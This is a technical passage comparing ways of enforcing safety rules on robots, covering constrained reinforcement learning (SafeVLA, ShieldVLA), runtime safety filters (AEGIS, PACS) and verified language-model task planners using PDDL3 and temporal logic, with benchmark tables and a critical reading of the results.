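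SPOC, a model for household robots, is a typical example. One part of the network encodes the instruction, another combines it with images from two cameras, and a third uses up to 100 steps of history to choose the next action from 20 options, such as moving ahead or turning right. The network never computes a cost, so an engineer who wants to keep the robot away from a vase has no term to edit. The engineer can add "and don't touch the vase" to the instruction, but nothing forces the network to use it, just as a driving network can ignore its destination.

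Developers can add a safety rule through training, which changes the model's weights, or through a safety filter, which changes the commands after the model produces them.

### Training against a limit on cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained safety into SPOC. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. The simulator charged a cost of 1 whenever the robot broke one of five rules:

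- Corners: the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- Blind spots: it collides with an object that it saw earlier but no longer has in view.
- Dangerous equipment: it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove.
- Fragile collections: while handling one object, it damages or displaces fragile ones nearby.
- Critical points: it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.

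These rules are explicit during training. The corner rule, for example, is a short program that compares the reachable and unreachable points around the robot on the map. The deployed robot has neither the map nor the program.

The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process, with reward r and cost c at each step and a limit d on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

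Here π is the policy, the rule by which the network picks actions, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight λ, the multiplier, changes during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] + \lambda d$$

Training alternates between two updates. One moves the network's weights toward a higher value of r − λc. The other adjusts the multiplier by comparing the current average cost J_C with the limit:

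$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - d)$$

For finding objects, Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit d to about 2.3, which is 20% of the cost the same kind of robot reached when trained for task success alone. With their step size of α = 0.035, an average of 12 violations per episode raises the multiplier λ by 0.34 in one update. Once the average falls to 1.85, each update lowers λ by only 0.016. This agrees with their training curves, where the cost fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps and λ took much longer to settle.

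The following are the success rates and average numbers of violations per episode in the test environment, Safety-CHORES. FLaRe is SPOC after reinforcement learning with a reward for the task only.

| Policy | Find: success | Find: violations | Pick up: success | Pick up: violations | Fetch: success | Fetch: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
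| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA had 84% fewer violations than FLaRe, and its success rate averaged about three percentage points higher. Safety and success conflict less here than one might expect, because a robot that keeps colliding with the same corner is also failing to find the object. FLaRe runs with more violations were more likely to fail.

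The improvement depended on the scenes as well as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the robot averaged 5.0 violations when searching for objects and succeeded in only 64.5% of episodes. Under a cost limit, a robot can learn only about violations it commits during training.

### What an expected-cost limit permits

If each collision counts as one unit and d = 0.1, the limit allows a collision in one episode in ten. The factor γ loosens the limit further by giving later collisions less weight. With γ = 0.99, the value used in SafeVLA's training, a collision at step 300 counts 5% as much as one at the start.

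SafeVLA's limits were far looser than 0.1, and its robot still averaged eight violations per fetching episode. Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested the method in *ShieldVLA* and counted an episode as a success only if it contained no violation. The success rate was 59% for navigation and 34% for fetching, compared with 86.5% and 63.7% in the original test. If the robots behaved alike in both tests, about a third of the navigation episodes and almost half of the fetching episodes originally counted as successes included at least one violation.

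A limit on the total can also hide which rules the robot breaks. The general problem statement gives each category its own limit, but SafeVLA's training procedure adds up the five costs and uses a single limit and multiplier. In one breakdown, corners and blind spots accounted for 11.5 of FLaRe's 12.0 violations per episode. A robot could therefore get under a limit of 2.3 by reducing violations in those two categories alone, without handling fragile objects any more carefully.

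SafeVLA was gentler with objects than FLaRe. Damage to fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.025 violations per episode, and falls of precariously placed objects fell from 0.22 to 0.055. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065, though these events are rare enough that the increase could be chance. Still, the claim by Zhang and colleagues that costs fell substantially in every category is true only in comparison with the original SPOC model.

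The limit on expected cost does not rule out an occasional disastrous run, but SafeVLA had fewer of them than FLaRe. In the runs Zhang and colleagues plotted, SafeVLA's cost never exceeded 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest.

Tayal and Nambi replace the sum with the worst moment of a run. They give each state s a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative during a violation, and define

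$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$$

This comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe. If V(s) is negative, every policy that starts from s eventually breaks the rule. A run with margins of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.5 scores −0.1 before discounting, even though the last margin is positive.

ShieldVLA learns an estimate of this value and uses it to switch between two training objectives. When the estimate for the robot's intended action is above a threshold, training updates the weights only to increase reward; otherwise, it updates them only to improve safety. Training therefore never trades reward against safety in any single state, although the strength of the safety update still depends on the average cost per episode. The finished policy runs without any check, and it still had an average cost of 1.4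 in navigation and 5.5 in fetching.

### Why a fixed penalty is not equivalent

A safety limit on an average, such as collisions per trip, can require behaviour that no fixed reward makes uniquely optimal. Suppose a robot can carry plates to a kitchen by a short route or a long one. The short route earns a reward of 1 but causes a collision on 20% of trips. The long route earns 0.6 and never causes one. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip, the best policy picks a route at random, taking each half the time, for an average reward of 0.8. A robot that always takes the same route either exceeds the limit or earns only 0.6.

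If a fixed penalty λ per collision replaces the limit, the short route is worth 1 − 0.2λ. The robot should always take the short route if λ is below 2 and the long route if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including those that exceed the limit. Changing the reward would not help, because in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so a random mixture can tie with it but never beat it. The standard treatment of constrained problems is Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which both SafeVLA and ShieldVLA draw on.

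The right penalty also depends on the building. This is what happens if an engineer finds the break-even penalty of 2 in one building and uses it in others:

| Trips with a collision on the short route | Break-even penalty | Best share of short trips | Result with the penalty fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.67 | 67% | Always the short route, which exceeds the limit |
| 20% | 2 | 50% | A tie |
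| 40% | 1 | 25% | Always the long route, which earns 0.6 instead of 0.7 |

The Safety-CHORES results also depended on the task. Adding a fixed penalty to FLaRe cut violations by about 60% in the finding and fetching tasks but did not reduce them in the picking-up task. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with several fixed penalties, and none of the policies that met the limit succeeded as often as the one trained with the adjustable multiplier.

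However, an adjustable multiplier can overshoot. In the kitchen example, λ rises while the robot takes the short route and falls while it takes the long one, so the policy may keep switching. Its average cost over training is then close to the limit, but the network saved at the end may always take the short route. Tayal and Nambi list such oscillation among the known weaknesses of Lagrangian training, although once SafeVLA's cost fell below its limit, it stayed there.

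Even the ideal solution is strange for plates, because the robot meets the limit by taking an avoidable route on half of its trips. An average limit makes more sense for harms that add up, such as wear on the wheels, than for a single irreversible accident.

### Changing the limit or adding a rule

An engineer has to retrain a SafeVLA robot to make it stricter. Training takes 15 million steps for finding or picking up objects and 25 million for fetching, and Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight high-end graphics processors. They tried limits of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. Stricter limits led to fewer violations, though the 10% limit may have slightly reduced task success.

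A network could instead take the limit as an extra input, if training varied the limit from episode to episode. The owner could then set a stricter limit at run time, within the range used in training. SafeVLA's network has no such input, and even with one, a new kind of rule would require retraining, as with Decision Diffuser's codes.

To add a rule, engineers must write a test that the simulator can apply, build scenes in which the robot is likely to break the rule, and retrain the robot. Tayal and Nambi make the test easier to write. A vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple statistical fit then converts the weighted scores into a safety margin, using only a label for whether anything unsafe happened in each episode. Engineers can therefore start with a sentence describing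 a new rule, but they must still retrain the robot before it follows that rule.

A robot trained on five rules would need less retraining if it also obeyed related ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five further rules, such as not getting stuck in doorways, which GPT-4 proposed after analysing unsafe runs. SafeVLA broke the new rules 0.5 times per episode and FLaRe 11.1 times. But 95% to 100% of the violations of each new rule also violated one of the original five, so the test mostly counted the same events again.

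There is better evidence that the learned caution does not depend on understanding the task. With garbled instructions, success in finding objects fell to 30%, but violations rose only from 1.9 to 2.5 per episode. When goals were practically impossible, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations and FLaRe 71.7. SafeVLA's robot tended to explore carefully for a while and then stop. This is a good way to fail, but an onlooker can't tell whether the robot stopped because the task is impossible or because the network made a mistake.

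### A safety layer around an unchanged model

A filter avoids retraining but needs to know the position and shape of whatever the robot must avoid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that extracts this geometry from images:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as a red milk carton.
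2. An object detector locates the named object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space.
4. The program removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. At each step, AEGIS finds the command closest to the model's own that satisfies the barrier condition, with α(h) = 10h, so the gripper can approach at no more than 20 cm per second when it is 2 cm away, and 5 cm per second when it is 0.5 cm away. If the model's command is already slow enough, AEGIS leaves it unchanged. The calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

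Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids enclose what they represent. The second condition can fail because their procedure removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, which may include the handle of a jug. The safety filter lets the gripper come within millimetres of the ellipsoid, close enough to hit a handle that sticks out of it.

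AEGIS was tested over 1,600 episodes on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles. The underlying model was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that generates actions from noise.

| Task group | Collision-free, π0.5 | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 | Task completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
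| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

AEGIS made collisions much less common, but they still occurred in 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these mostly to perception errors, but also to contact with the rest of the arm, which the gripper's ellipsoid doesn't cover. *VLPSA* (2026) addresses protecting the whole body.

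With AEGIS, the robot also completed more tasks in three of the four groups, partly because it knocked over fewer obstacles, which could hide the object it was looking for. The benchmark counts a task as completed even if the robot hit something, so the averages show only that somewhere between 36% and 67.5% of episodes with AEGIS were both successful and free of collisions.

### When a safe correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

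On the long tasks, AEGIS lowered the completion rate from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that a robot could avoid an obstacle and then fail to finish the task. The filter might lift the gripper to a height that was rare in the training data, where the model's commands became erratic and the robot did not recover.

The model's next commands then depend on unfamiliar inputs (camera images from a lifted arm), as they did when the pothole cost pushed a car toward the centre line. The filter may have to correct those commands too, which can take the arm further from anything in the demonstrations. The barrier condition only compares a command with the obstacle, so it doesn't check whether the model can carry on from the resulting position.

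Longer tasks allow more time for such errors, which may explain the drop. But the evidence is mixed, because AEGIS raised the completion rate on the same tasks from 36% to 44% when the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it.

### Braking without leaving the path

PACS, the filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), avoids unfamiliar positions by changing only the robot's speed, as PC-Diffuser does for a car. It is for policies that output several actions at once. It turns these actions into a path through the intended joint positions, then computes the fastest motion the joints allow along that path.

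PACS checks a short continuation of this motion, followed by an emergency stop on the same path, up to a thousand times a second. It calculates every place the robot could occupy in that time and every place a nearby person could reach. If the person can move a hand at 2 metres per second and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand could be anywhere within 40 centimetres of its current position. If the two regions overlap, the check fails and the robot carries out the last emergency stop that passed. The guarantee holds only if the tracker's error has a known bound and the person stays within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

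Some tasks involve touching people, so PACS can limit the energy of an impact instead of forbidding contact. The limit is 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot might clamp against something, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. If the arm's effective mass were 3 kilograms, these limits would allow speeds of up to about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres per second.

Braking could itself produce inputs unlike the training data if a policy is trained on demonstrations at normal speed. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policy images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slow arm produces much the same inputs as a fast one.

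Each combination below ran 30 times on a real robot arm. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, and the other policies are diffusion policies trained for one task.

| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Take a block from a hand | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
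| Take a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Put a fork in a mouth | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

PACS eliminated the violations, which occurred in every run without it. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tested a filter based on a control barrier function, which pushed the arm away from the person. With this filter, the arm succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% with PACS, and its recorded paths often left the region that the demonstrations covered. Both filters were applied to the same kind of policy, so this is good evidence that the detours caused many of the failures.

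In simulation, PACS succeeded in about 70% of runs and the barrier-function filter in 4%, compared with 91% for the unfiltered policy with its usual controller. To use PACS, the team had to convert the policy's commands into joint angles. This conversion lowered the success rate to 70% before any braking, so the safety check itself had almost no effect on success.

A robot that can only brake will stop in front of a milk carton in its path and stay there, which is safe but useless. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. Their filter is suited to avoiding people, who usually move on, and AEGIS to avoiding stationary objects.

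### Training and filtering on the same tasks

The SafeLIBERO and Safety-CHORES results come from different robots and tasks, so they can't show whether training or filtering works better. Tayal and Nambi compared the two approaches more directly on two Safety-CHORES tasks, again counting a run as a success only if the robot finished without a violation. VisionCBF is a barrier-function method that works from camera images.

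| Method | Navigation: safe success | Navigation: cost | Fetching: safe success | Fetching: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.8 | 34% | 9.0 |
| VisionCBF | 24% | 1.2 | 18% | 6.3 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.4 | 49% | 5.5 |

VisionCBF had a lower average cost than SafeVLA on both tasks but completed far fewer episodes safely. On navigation, it completed fewer safely than the robot did with no safety method. This pattern is consistent with corrections that prevent unsafe behavior but also keep the robot from reaching its goal.

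Tayal also led the work on VisionCBF, so the baseline is unlikely to be deliberately weak. However, these results come from one method on one kind of robot. AEGIS improved both safety and task completion on most of its tasks, perhaps because filtering with geometry from depth cameras is easier on a tabletop than camera-based filtering is in a multi-room house.

### Rules that distance cannot express

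AEGIS can't make a robot grip an egg more gently to avoid cracking it while carrying it. AEGIS measures the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, and an object in the gripper no longer counts as an obstacle. The model's outputs include a grip command, but the barrier function doesn't depend on it.

The vision-language model in AEGIS identifies which object is an obstacle, so the robot can still touch the bowl it has been told to pick up. But it identifies only one obstacle, and a crystal glass would get the same ellipsoid and clearance as a cardboard box of the same shape.

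Filters can limit more than distance. The energy limits in PACS restrict how hard the robot may hit someone, and an engineer could set a similar limit for an egg after measuring what force cracks it. Each limit requires a known threshold and a sensor or model that can check it.

SafeVLA can train on any rule whose violation the simulator can detect, including rules about events such as a knife falling off a table. The robot learns by trial how to avoid the event, so nobody has to write a formula for it. The category for fragile objects covers damage to things near the one the robot is handling, but largely leaves out how firmly the robot grips. Every violation counts the same, so breaking a vase is treated as no worse than touching a wall in a corner. Zhang and colleagues note that violations could be weighted by severity, but somebody would have to choose the weights for each setting.

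Several methods bring ideas from safety filters into training, so the constraint ends up in the model's weights. ShieldVLA learns the kind of safety value used in filters, but applies it only while training the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model under cost constraints inside a learned video model, which predicts the collision risk of an action before the robot takes it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SORL, which estimates the probability of a future failure and uses it to steer training toward safer exploration and recovery.

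Hu and colleagues instead propose widening the training data to cover the positions a filter pushes the robot into. The filter would still enforce the clearance at run time, and the model would have learned how to continue after a detour. A new obstacle would then need retraining only if avoiding it took the arm somewhere the wider data also missed.

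## Language-model task planners: safety rules learned in training or checked by a verifier

A filter such as AEGIS checks one motor command at a time, so it can't enforce a rule about the order of whole steps, such as turning off the stove before leaving the kitchen. A task planner produces a sequence of these steps, each a named action such as pick, move or place, and a separate controller turns each action into motion. A large language model can write such a plan from a request in ordinary language, but it may skip a step or break a rule.

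### Actions, goals and rules in PDDL

Engineers usually describe these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the available actions and the facts that can be true or false, such as whether the robot is holding the soup. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

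Suppose a robot is in a kitchen with a pot of soup on a lit stove, and its goal is to have the soup on the dining table. The robot needs a free hand to pick up the soup or to turn off the stove. The shortest plan has three steps: pick up the soup, move to the dining room, and put the soup on the table. This plan reaches the goal but leaves the stove on.

PDDL3, a later version of the language, adds constraints on the whole sequence of states. An engineer could write the stove rule as

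```
(:constraints (always (or (at robot kitchen) (off stove))))
```

The robot must be in the kitchen whenever the stove is on. The three-step plan breaks this rule as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. In the repaired plan, the robot turns off the stove first, then picks up the soup, moves and puts it down.

PDDL3 also has a "sometime-before" operator, which would require only that the stove has been off at some point before the robot reaches the dining room. The robot could turn the stove off, turn it on again to heat some water, and leave with the stove still on. A checker would accept this plan because it satisfies the rule as written.

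Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot express a rule about actions, such as moving the yellow block immediately after the red one. It also cannot limit the height of a stack unless someone adds a fact about height to the domain.

### How the rules enter training

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write plans that obey PDDL3 constraints. They used four standard domains, in which a planner stacks blocks, ferries cars, carries objects between rooms or tightens nuts. For each domain they wrote safety rules, such as tightening the nuts in a fixed order or never using a certain gripper. The conventional planner OPTIC solved each problem under its rules, and the checking program VAL confirmed the solution. The models then learned to reproduce these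 plans from prompts containing the problem and its rules.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model wrote eight plans for each problem, VAL classified them, and training made plans that scored above the group's average more likely. A successful plan scored 1, an unreadable plan scored −1, and other failures scored in between, depending on the kind of failure and how far the plan got.

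Much the same group later built SLoSa, which trains small models that can run on a robot's own computer. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, changed the ranking of failures. With the published settings, the soup plans would score as follows:

| Plan | Verdict | SafeGen-LLM score | SLoSa score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up soup, move, put down | Breaks the stove rule | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| Pick up soup, turn off stove, move, put down | Fails, because the hand is full | −0.45 | −0.78 |
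| Turn off stove | Safe, but goal not reached | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Turn off stove, pick up soup, move, put down | Success | 1 | 1 |

SafeGen-LLM penalises breaking a safety rule more than failing a precondition, on the grounds that a failed action need not lead to an unsafe state. SLoSa does the reverse, because a plan that cannot run to the end has no complete sequence of states to check. SLoSa's training therefore penalises a plan that leaves the stove on less than one that attempts an impossible step. The difference matters less if a verifier checks the plan before the robot moves, since the verifier rejects both plans.

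Fan and colleagues intended every plan in a worse category to score below every plan in a milder one, but their published score ranges overlap. A plan whose last step fails can score −0.3, while a safe plan that achieves none of its goals, which is in a milder category, scores −0.4.

Both systems apply the rule as a penalty during training. Like SafeVLA's limit on expected cost, this penalty does not guarantee that the trained model will never produce an unsafe plan.

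### SafeGen-LLM on new problems in familiar domains

The table gives average outcomes over the four domains, with 50 test problems in each. Qwen3-14B and Llama-8B are openly available language models with about 14 and 8 billion parameters.

| Model and stage | Success | Broke a safety rule | Failed a precondition | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 1.0% | 11.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
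| Qwen3-14B, after imitation | 87.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-8B, before training | 0.0% | 4.0% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-8B, after imitation | 72.0% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-8B, after reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |

Imitation accounted for most of the gain in success. For the larger model, reinforcement learning then cut the number of plans that broke a rule from eight in 200 to one. The untrained Llama model had a low violation rate because nearly all of its plans failed before they could break a rule.

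Fan and colleagues base their claim to outperform frontier commercial models on a comparison with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. GPT-5 Nano solved 18% of the block problems, 20% of the ferry problems and 94% of the carrying problems. They ran the much stronger GPT-5.2 only in a separate speed test on larger problems, where it solved all 48.

Fan and colleagues' evidence for "cross-domain" generalisation comes from training each model on all four domains and testing it on new problems from the same four, with the same kinds of rule. The results show that the models can apply a familiar kind of rule to a new arrangement of three to six blocks, but not whether they could do so in an unfamiliar setting such as a kitchen.

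The models had seen only PDDL3 in training, so problems translated into English were a harder test. On these, the Qwen model's success rate fell from 95.5% to 84% and its violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%.

### SLoSa and the order of the checks

SLoSa's training set includes a rule only if it changes what the planner has to do. Xu and colleagues first find an ordinary plan for a problem, then add a rule that this plan breaks, and keep the problem only if another plan satisfies both the goal and the rule. In the soup example, the stove rule would pass this test, but a rule against putting the soup on the floor would not, because the three-step plan already obeys it.

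To measure the effect of this selection, they trained three versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by imitation alone on equally large training sets, and tested each on the same 200 prompts with rules. The version trained on plans without rules reached the goal in 35 cases and broke a rule in 28 of them. When half of the rules in the training set changed the plan, the model reached the goal in 112 cases and broke a rule in 6. When all of them did, it reached the goal in 119 cases and broke a rule in 1. A model trained only on plans without rules evidently ignores most of the rules in its prompt.

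The verifier checks a complete plan in a fixed order. It asks whether it can read the plan, then whether every action's preconditions hold, then whether the sequence of states satisfies the rules, and finally whether the plan reaches the goal. The first failure determines the category. These are the results after both stages of training, alongside two large commercial models that received only the prompt:

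| Model | Success | Broke a safety rule | Failed a precondition | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 55.5% | 13.5% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 4.0% |
| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 74.0% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

The verifier checked a plan against the rules only if every action in it was possible, and most of the commercial models' plans failed that first test. Among the plans it did check, it found very few violations, even from models without special training. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 executable plans, one broke a rule. The commercial models' main difficulty was keeping track of what the robot could do at each step.

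The large models may also have been at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues had all models answer without writing out intermediate reasoning. The earlier GPT-5.2 took about 100 seconds for each of the 48 problems it solved. The comparison shows that a small trained model can beat a large one that answers at once, which is useful for a robot with a small computer. It provides little evidence of what the large models can do with time to reason.

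SLoSa can also run with a repair loop called SafePilot, which passes the verifier's feedback to the model and asks for a new plan. With up to three rounds, the Llama model's success rate rose from 74% to 77.5%. Training also reduced the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in the loop. The fully trained model used about 1,800 per problem, compared with 5,200 for the untrained model, which almost never produced an acceptable plan.

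### Familiar rules, new rules and rejected plans

These results combine three ways of getting plans that follow rules. The model may follow the kinds of rules in its training data, which is mostly what the SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa tests measure. It may follow a new kind of rule written in the prompt. Or an external program may reject plans that break a rule, which doesn't require the model to interpret the rule at all.

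Language models have struggled with new rules in the prompt. Huang and colleagues added a one-sentence constraint, such as a required order of moves, to each of 200 planning problems and tested four reasoning models. Performance roughly halved, both when the models wrote plans directly and when they translated the problem into a formal language for a conventional solver.

Rules can make planning harder by making the task much longer. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent needs 4 actions to reach a red ball. If it must keep a green door locked, visit a certain room and then get a box into another room, it needs 14. Three leading models of the time produced invalid plans. One ignored the rule about the box. The other two broke preconditions, by picking up a box the agent was not facing and by dropping one in front of a door. A rule can therefore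 cause failures that a verifier doesn't count as safety violations.

Only the external verifier provides a guarantee. If it works correctly, every plan it accepts satisfies every encoded rule, regardless of which model produced the plan or whether the rule appeared in training. An engineer can add a rule without retraining the model, as long as the formal language can express it.

The guarantee covers only the symbolic model, so a plan that passes the verifier can still fail when the robot carries it out. Xu and colleagues ran SLoSa on a desktop robot arm that stacked blocks. In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. In the other five, the arm placed blocks too imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach. The symbolic model recorded which block was on which, but not whether the stack would stay up.

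The check also depends on a correct description of the scene. In the arm trials, a vision-language model wrote the PDDL3 problem from two photographs and a description of the rules. If such a model recorded a lit stove as off, the verifier would accept the three-step soup plan. *EvoPlan* (2026) adds another layer of rules that apply to measurements of the robot and its surroundings during execution.

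### Enforcing temporal logic while the model plans

A verifier that waits for the complete plan finds errors late. Other systems check each action as the language model proposes it. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, whose operators include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The stove rule is

$$G(\text{in kitchen} \lor \text{stove off})$$

A program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions that tracks how much of the rule the robot has satisfied. The system blocks any action that would leave no path to an accepting state.

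*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses such an automaton to check the actions GPT-4 proposes. When an action would break a rule, the system reports which one to GPT-4 and prompts it for a different action. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into formulas, and an expert checks the translation.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses constrained decoding, which changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next action. In one example, a drone's planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75 and landmark B 0.19. Going to A would break a rule, so the system sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which raises B to 0.76.

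The table shows what enforcement did to completed tasks. For SELP, the last column counts plans that satisfied the user's whole command.

| Test | How the rules applied | Task completed | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip, simulated household | In the prompt only | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, simulated household | Automaton, translation unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, simulated household | Automaton, translation checked by an expert | 98% | 100% |
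| SELP, drone | Trained planner, no enforcement | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| SELP, drone | Trained planner, constrained decoding | 100% | 95.2% |
| SELP, tabletop arm | Trained planner, no enforcement | 88.4% | 69.6% |
| SELP, tabletop arm | Trained planner, constrained decoding | 99.4% | 93.6% |

With correct formulas, enforcement did not reduce the number of completed tasks. SELP completed more tasks with enforcement, probably because the formula covers the task as well as the rules, so the automaton rejects a plan that stops early. But SELP's planning time for the drone rose from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds, and its safe flights took 7.6% longer.

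Mistranslated rules reduce the number of tasks completed, because they may forbid a step the robot needs. In a simpler household test, where the rules only restricted the order in which the robot visited rooms, Safety Chip completed 76% of tasks with unchecked formulas and 98% with checked ones. SELP reduces translation errors without an expert. It generates up to 200 translations of each command and uses the largest group of logically equivalent ones. This raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98% for the drone commands. The remaining translation errors, along with timeouts, help explain why SELP's plans satisfied the command in only about 95% of cases despite the automaton.

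Wu and colleagues also tested SELP on unfamiliar domains, a test that SafeGen-LLM lacks. When they trained the planner on drone tasks and tested it on the tabletop arm, 87.2% of its plans satisfied the command. Training on the arm and testing on the drone gave 86.6%. The automaton needs no training, so its protection still applied in the domain where the planner had not been trained.

An automaton for the rules does not contain the preconditions of actions, so it would let the robot pick up the soup first and then have no free hand for the stove. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) adds PDDL preconditions and effects to constrained decoding, so the planner can choose only actions that are possible in the current symbolic state. *SafeDec* applies constrained decoding to navigation models that output movements directly.

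All of these systems need someone to write the rules. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) criticizes temporal-logic methods for requiring people to list every safety condition in advance.

### When the goal and the rules conflict

Suppose the stove's knob is broken, so the robot can't turn it off. No plan can then deliver the soup and obey the rule.

SafeGen-LLM has no way to report that a problem is unsolvable. Fan and colleagues kept only problems that the OPTIC planner could solve, and they prompt the model to output only action steps. Given an unsolvable problem, the model would presumably write an invalid plan.

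SLoSa's training set also contains only solvable problems. If its verifier rejected three attempts, the robot would stay still, which is safe. But the Llama model found no acceptable plan for 45 of the 200 solvable test problems, so a rejection does not show that the task is impossible.

Yang and colleagues tested such conflicts in three trials on a real four-legged robot, using rules that contradicted the task. Safety Chip detected the contradiction and aborted without entering an unsafe state. GPT-4 with the rules only in its prompt tried to complete the task and broke the rules, as did a planner that wrote its plan as code. Three trials is a small sample, but the difference is unsurprising because only Safety Chip could block an action.

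Wu and colleagues report no comparable test for SELP, and they acknowledge that it has no feedback mechanism. If the rules contradicted each other, the automaton would have no accepting path and every action would have zero probability, which a programmer could detect. But the formula contains no information about whether the stove's knob is broken, so the automaton would still allow turning off the stove as a step.

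A conventional planner can in principle prove that no plan exists by trying every reachable state, but in practice it may run out of time first. In Fan and colleagues' speed test, OPTIC solved only 22 of the 48 larger block problems within five minutes. A search that reaches the time limit without finding a plan does not establish whether one exists.

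## Planning in a learned latent space: searching over a cost or predicting the action directly

A PDDL planner can enforce a rule about the stove because an engineer defined a fact called "off stove". A latent world model learns its own description of the world, which has no named parts. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a vector (a list of numbers) called the latent state. A predictor network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A planner can then use the predictor to test actions before the robot moves.

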